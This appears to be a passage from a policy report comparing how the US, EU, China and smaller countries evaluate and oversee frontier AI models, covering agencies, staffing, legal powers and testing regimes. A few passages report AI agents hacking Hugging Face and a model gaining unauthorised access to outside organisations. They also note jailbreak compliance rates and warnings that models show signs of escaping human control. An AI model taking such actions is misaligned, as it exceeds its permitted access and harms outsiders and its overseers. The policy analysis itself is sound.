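On 2 June, a week before the Journal's report, Trump signed an executive order that gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. The order directs the Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced models' hacking abilities. These officials also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Developers can submit a covered model for review before release, but Tech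 Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch.

There is a good case for involving the NSA, since it probably knows more about hacking than any civilian agency and a public report on exactly what a model can break into could help attackers. But the benchmark covers only cyber capability, and the NSA is also a customer. Mitchell cited an Axios report that it was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model the company had restricted to about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities. An agency that wants such tools now helps decide which models are worrying and who hears about it. The list of agencies in "Gold Eagle", a new White House clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, did not include the civilian centre.

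Voluntary review may still have some force. Morris reported that some companies had adjusted launches or access to new models while they dealt with government review requests and export controls. Such informal pressure can work, but outsiders cannot easily tell what officials asked for or why.

### Closer to the White House

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or tone down the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

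The British case gives the hopeful reading some support, because AISI benefited from its early closeness to the Prime Minister. But AISI publishes its evaluations, while the American centre had already stopped publishing its own, so outsiders would have no findings to check for a change of tone. If the hopeful reading is right, the centre should also get a larger budget and a permanent director, but it had neither by early November.

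A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or underfund. On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the administration requested for 2027. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre may hire.

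In July Obernolte was still asking the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, what the centre needed. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quoted Kratsios as agreeing that it needed more resources. A similar bill that the committee approved in 2024 never became law, and even if this one passes, Congress has to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte has also included the centre in a draft package that would override many state AI laws, which could tie a popular measure to a bitterly contested one.

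Some people close to the president also support a statute. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) wants Congress to authorise the centre so that its mission survives political turnover. He worries about a future Democratic administration, but a statute would also protect the centre from a Republican one.

### An accord that relies on auditors

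The administration's main answer to the risks of frontier AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September. It gives the centre no stated role. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it. A committee of independent board members hears from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

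In December the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to a White House statement carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

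The scheme resembles the one for company accounts, where internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a board committee check one another. But listed companies also answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). After the Enron fraud, Congress concluded that audit firms were too lenient with the clients who paid them, and in 2002 it created a public board to inspect the auditors. The accord creates no equivalent of either body. Each company picks and pays its own auditor, and the Associated Press noted that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

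The obvious candidate is the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump set up days after the signing under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) noted that the task force has no statutory authority. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October and had only 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, a period that ends about two weeks after the January deadlines. Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have one, and Clayton used to chair the SEC, which oversees it and can reject its rules. An AI version would need an overseer with similar powers and its own technical staff. The testing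 centre could supply the staff, but $10 million a year is unlikely to be enough.

### Hiring, firing and hiring again

Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice-chairs, also runs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. In July he told a graduating class of technology fellows that the government "has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The government itself recently caused some of this shortage.

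Biden's 2023 executive order started an AI Talent Surge. The Office of Personnel Management gave agencies direct-hire authority for technical AI jobs, which let them skip most of the usual ranking of candidates, and agencies also recruited through fellowships. The Department of Homeland Security planned an AI Corps of 50 people. The White House counted more than 150 hires across the government by April 2024 and more than 200 by July. These numbers are small for a civilian workforce of over two million, and many recruits filled supporting roles such as data management.

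Trump's return reversed much of this within weeks. In January 2025 he turned the US Digital Service, a team that repaired government websites and software, into the US DOGE Service, the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign. Managers dismissed about 40 of its staff in February, and another 21 resigned in protest. On 1 March the government closed 18F, a team that built software for other agencies. NIST dismissed dozens of employees who were still on probation. New federal employees have weak job protection, so agencies could most easily remove their most recent recruits.

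In December 2025 the same administration launched the Tech Force, which places early-career technologists in agencies for up to two years. It drew over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, but hiring was slow. Ten people had started work by May 2026, about 60 by June and about 500 by November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The goal for the first cohort was 1,000. Five hundred engineers in a year is still far more than the Talent Surge managed, although presumably most will work on agencies' own systems and few will test a frontier model. Two years is also a short time to learn how an agency works. A House bill would let some of the engineers stay (Newhouse, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, 2026).

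Low pay, the usual explanation for the shortage, makes hiring harder in both the United States and Britain, but it cannot account for the difference between them. In 2025 ordinary federal salaries were capped at $195,200, while Mahmood put the median for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. Recruits may also have to sell shares in their former employers. But AISI filled its posts even though its top advertised salary that year was worth about the same as the American maximum.

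### How rules harden

Jennifer Pahlka, who helped to found the US Digital Service, puts more of the blame on rules. Her book *Recoding America* (2023) describes engineers at the defence contractor Raytheon who were writing control software for GPS satellites. They had to include a component called an enterprise service bus, which slowed the system down. The law behind the requirement did not mention this component, but successive offices had each made general advice slightly firmer until it became compulsory.

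In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, Pahlka (2024) explains why this keeps happening. A federal information security law offers about 300 safeguards, from which a competent team should choose those that fit its software. But several layers of managers must approve the choice, and most of them cannot judge it. An official who approved a shorter list will look careless if something goes wrong, whereas nobody gets into trouble for demanding all 300. So the team implements them all and has less time for the testing that would make the software secure.

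The same thing happens in hiring. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a contest to find security flaws in Pentagon software, then applied for a job at the Defense Department. A human resources officer who did not recognise the programming tools on his résumé rejected him, and the department advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years. Direct-hire authority was supposed to prevent such cases, but Pahlka called the results of the Talent Surge "middling". Agencies had outsourced so much work that many did not know what they would use AI experts for and asked their vendors instead.

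Pahlka was writing about the government's own use of AI, and some of the safeguards she regards as obstacles arguably protect people. She worried that a right to appeal an AI system's decisions would be a barricade. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated system for unemployment benefits wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and an easy appeal to a person could have spared many of them. Congress chose other obstacles deliberately. Pete Waterman, a federal technology official, wrote in August 2026 that the legal preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult, and his agency temporarily put him on leave. Pahlka does not want to abolish constraints, and her argument is strongest against rules that stop experts from judging other experts. It is weaker against rules that limit what politicians can do to an agency, as the dismissals of 2025 suggest.

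### Advice to Congress and public compute

Congress once had its own technical experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office had a board split evenly between the parties and wrote long studies of subjects such as missile defence and genetic engineering. A new Republican majority cut off its funding in 1995, when it had about 140 full-time staff and cost about $22 million a year. The Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, took over parts of its work, and GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. The House voted that year for $6 million to restart the old office, but the final budget left the money out. GAO can now do some testing. FedScoop reported in November 2026 that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable terror plans in a GAO test. GAO is better shielded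 from the White House than the testing centre because it belongs to Congress, but the president nominates its head. Democrats questioned Trump's nominee, Eric Ueland, about his independence, also in November 2026.

Researchers outside the companies also lack computing power. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in 2024 to give academics and teachers computing time and data, partly donated by technology companies. An official task force had put the cost of a full version at $2.6 billion over six years. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to make the resource permanent, and Obernolte warned that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. But the administration's 2027 budget would cut the NSF's regular funding by more than half, to $4 billion. The resource serves researchers and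 students rather than government testers. The Energy Department owns three of the world's fastest supercomputers, but its own scientists and the nuclear weapons programme already use them, so the testing centre would have to compete for time.

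## The European Union, China and countries with few AI experts

Officials in the European Union and China, unlike those in Britain and the United States, have legal powers to demand information about a model and block its release to the public. The EU is short of staff to use these powers. China has reviewed hundreds of chatbots, but mainly for their answers about politics. Most other countries have few AI experts and are unlikely to see a model before its release.

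### What the AI Office may do

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models advanced enough to pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties.

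The European Commission would normally start by asking for documents. *Article 91* lets it demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Article 93*, it can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, a provider that ignores one faces a fine under *Article 101* of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information can lead to the same fine.

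The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the detailed rules in July 2026. Testers may demand source code, model weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can make the provider switch off logging that would let it watch them work. They can also use the infrastructure that hosts the model, so the Office needs less compute of its own. AISI has to negotiate for anything comparable. The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if it has prima facie evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. Fines take longer, because the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the penalty, so the technical evidence has to hold up in court.

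Providers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment, to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, but did not change the four powers over general-purpose models. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the package also gave the Office sole charge, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For this work, the Office can now carry out on-site inspections and impose periodic penalty payments.

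### Too few people, hired slowly

The Office had more than 140 staff before its powers took effect, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, gave these figures in a parliamentary reply reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). She added that most had technical backgrounds, seemingly referring to the safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36. The safety and compliance units, which do most of the enforcement, employed 71 people in total, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. AISI has more than 71 technical staff, though it has no law to enforce.

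Pay is part of the reason. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring* estimated that a technology specialist hired in a 2024 recruitment round would take home about €4,180 a month with two years' experience and no children, or about €6,170 with more than five years' experience and two small children. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed. These are good salaries in most of Europe, but AISI's top advertised salary was much higher, and at least two of the Office's staff had left for AISI that year.

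The hiring rules narrow the field further. For about 40 posts expected in 2027, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) requires EU citizenship, two EU languages and a pass in a computer-based multiple-choice test. The citizenship rule excludes experienced model testers from elsewhere, whereas AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. Contracts last one year and can be extended to a maximum of six, so the Office will lose people just as they become experienced, and some will presumably go to the companies they supervised. The hiring also depends on the 2027 budget. The Omnibus added a promise of "adequate resources" for the Office, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but the promise applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it doesn't oblige anyone to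 provide the money.

Hiring can be slow. The European Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024, and Euronews (2025) reported that the post was still empty the following May. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, got the job in summer 2026, around the time the enforcement powers began.

It is unclear how many people the Office needs. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, those two units will have about 110 people.

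### Borrowed experts

Outsiders can supply some of the expertise the Office lacks. The European Commission has appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which can trigger an evaluation, and the Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without another selection process. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help evaluate risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

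The independence rules may make it harder to hire the most experienced evaluators. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research know the leading models well partly because they have agreements with the companies that develop them. These contracts do not automatically rule them out, but a company unhappy with a harsh evaluation could cite them to challenge the evaluator's independence. The Office also needs its own staff to check the contractors' work.

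### Enforcement so far

The only known enforcement so far has been requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

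Some of the EU AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Unlike AISI, the Office could then threaten them with a fine.

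Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times called this a murky area for enforcement. The exemption makes some sense for a university experiment, but the Hugging Face hack happened during a test and still harmed an outsider. It is also a weak excuse for a model that Europeans are already using, and Stan identified one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. If the exemption holds, Europe's powers, like Britain's voluntary agreements, will not cover models that companies use internally.

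Politics could hold the Office back too. It is part of the Commission, which also worries about Europe's competitiveness and its relations with Washington. According to Uuk's newsletter, Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation. A statute protects the Office from the kind of sudden announcement that changed AISI's emphasis, but this protection is limited because laws can change quickly. The Omnibus took only about eight months from proposal to law.

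National authorities, which enforce much of the rest of the Act, are further behind. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point. The deadline was August 2025.

### How a Chinese chatbot gets permission

The main regulator of chatbots offered to the Chinese public is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is both a government agency and an office of the Communist Party. Under rules on generative AI in force since August 2023, providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, this covers any chatbot open to the public.

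The company enters its algorithm in a national registry that the CAC opened in 2022. It describes what the algorithm does and how it works, and submits a security self-assessment. The public can look up a short version of the filing. Registration gives officials a record of which companies run which algorithms, but it is not the main hurdle.

For that, the company has to assess the model itself. China's national cybersecurity standards committee set out how in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), and a national standard that took the same approach replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 98% must be acceptable. They then write three banks of questions and put a sample from each to the model:

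| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and provocative questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all. The chatbot has to give acceptable answers to most questions on subjects such as the political system, history and ethnic groups.

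The company sends its results, question banks and list of blocked keywords to the CAC's provincial office, which tests the model with its own questions. If the office is satisfied, it passes the file to the central CAC for a final review. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Hangzhou AI company who said the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons and had needed months of adjustments. A company that builds on someone else's approved model only has to register with the local office.

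The CAC had approved 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. By then, local offices had also registered about 300 applications built on approved models. After a service launches, the CAC can demand explanations of its data and algorithms and order its suspension. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products. This is infrastructural power in Mann's terms, and no Western government reviews chatbots before release on a similar scale.

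### What the Chinese review can and cannot find

The 2024 text lists 31 risks. Eight concern breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging its image, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The questions a model must refuse come only from the first two groups. The text also tells providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these.

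Adding a bank of questions about pathogens would catch a chatbot that recites a dangerous recipe, but severe risks usually need a different kind of test. The tester has to spend days trying to get round the safeguards, give the model tools, and know enough biology to tell a useful answer from one that only sounds plausible. China's rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so, like Europe's, they take effect when a model is released.

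There is some evidence that a model can pass the review and still be easy to misuse. In September 2025 the US centre tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreaking technique and found that the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre is part of a rival government, and it tested downloaded weights without any filters that DeepSeek's own service might add. But anyone can download the weights, so a review that concentrates on the public service misses the version a criminal would choose.

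The CAC leaves much of the technical work to others. Companies write the test questions, run the tests and report the results, and some help draft the standards. Expertise on frontier risks is mostly in universities and state-backed laboratories. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with the consultancy Concordia AI, published a framework for these risks, and its researchers tested models for dangers including deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons. None of the models crossed the researchers' red lines. China's counterpart to AISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of such institutions. It has no power to stop a model's release, and the CAC does not require frontier tests like the Shanghai laboratory's for approval.

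That may be starting to change. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news outlet ifeng. If "whole life cycle" includes training and internal use, the standards would cover more than the current rules do. The same month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. But the government put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and did not produce one. The CAC is also not independent of the Party leaders it answers to, and they would use stronger technical powers against whatever they consider dangerous, including dissent.

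### A network for sharing tests

Governments without a large institute can borrow methods from those that have one. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The new name, like those of the British and American institutes, leaves out "safety".

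Its joint tests are the most useful thing a small member gets. In an exercise that Singapore reported in June 2025, members tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They translated thousands of prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy, and had both people and a language model judge the answers. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks, and the language model made enough mistakes in judging that people still had to check its work. British testers could not have assessed how a model behaves in Kiswahili without speakers of the language, so Kenya could contribute to the exercise as well as learn from it. A later exercise tested AI agents for fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity risks.

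Membership of the network does not bring legal powers or a right to see unreleased models. Larger members do not have to pass on what companies tell them in confidence, and they can hardly share classified tests. The network also depends on a few governments continuing to do most of the work. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and by October 2026 the EU and 20 other countries had backed the idea, according to Uuk. A small country might get more from such a body than from trying to build its own AISI, if the body had some right to see unreleased models.

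### The countries outside

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body compared the membership of seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. These counts reflect which countries were invited as much as which had the capacity to take part. One of the initiatives was a statement by the G7 group of rich democracies, which few countries could have joined. A country can also sign a declaration without employing anyone who could test a model.

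The advisory body proposed a network of training centres and a global fund to supply money, compute and expertise to countries that lack them. UN members agreed in September 2024 to explore ways of paying for this, and Secretary-General António Guterres later suggested a voluntary fund of $1 billion to $3 billion. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, he was still appealing for the $3 billion. The UN has made more progress on cheaper proposals, setting up a 40-member scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments.

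More money has come from outside the UN. Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million for AI in Africa in 2023, and in 2025 a group of governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest, with $400 million.

One objection to such programmes is that they teach countries to use AI rather than oversee it. A grant for a crop-disease app or a language dataset may do a lot of good, but it does not give a ministry the skills to check a foreign company's safety claims. Donors and recipients both have reasons to prefer the app, because its benefits are often easier to see than a regulator's. The UN proposals concentrate on giving poorer countries access to compute, data and training so that they share in AI's benefits.

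The two kinds of skill overlap. Engineers who adapt a model to Hausa will notice where its safeguards fail in that language, and they could test models for a regulator if one existed to hire them. The African programme also included a promise to help at least ten countries write sound AI rules. But graduates of these programmes can earn more building products, often abroad, than working for government, so a fund that trains engineers without paying for public posts may mostly train people for other employers. Creating a few permanent jobs in a ministry or a shared regional body, and including those staff in the joint tests, would cost far less than a data centre and do more for oversight.
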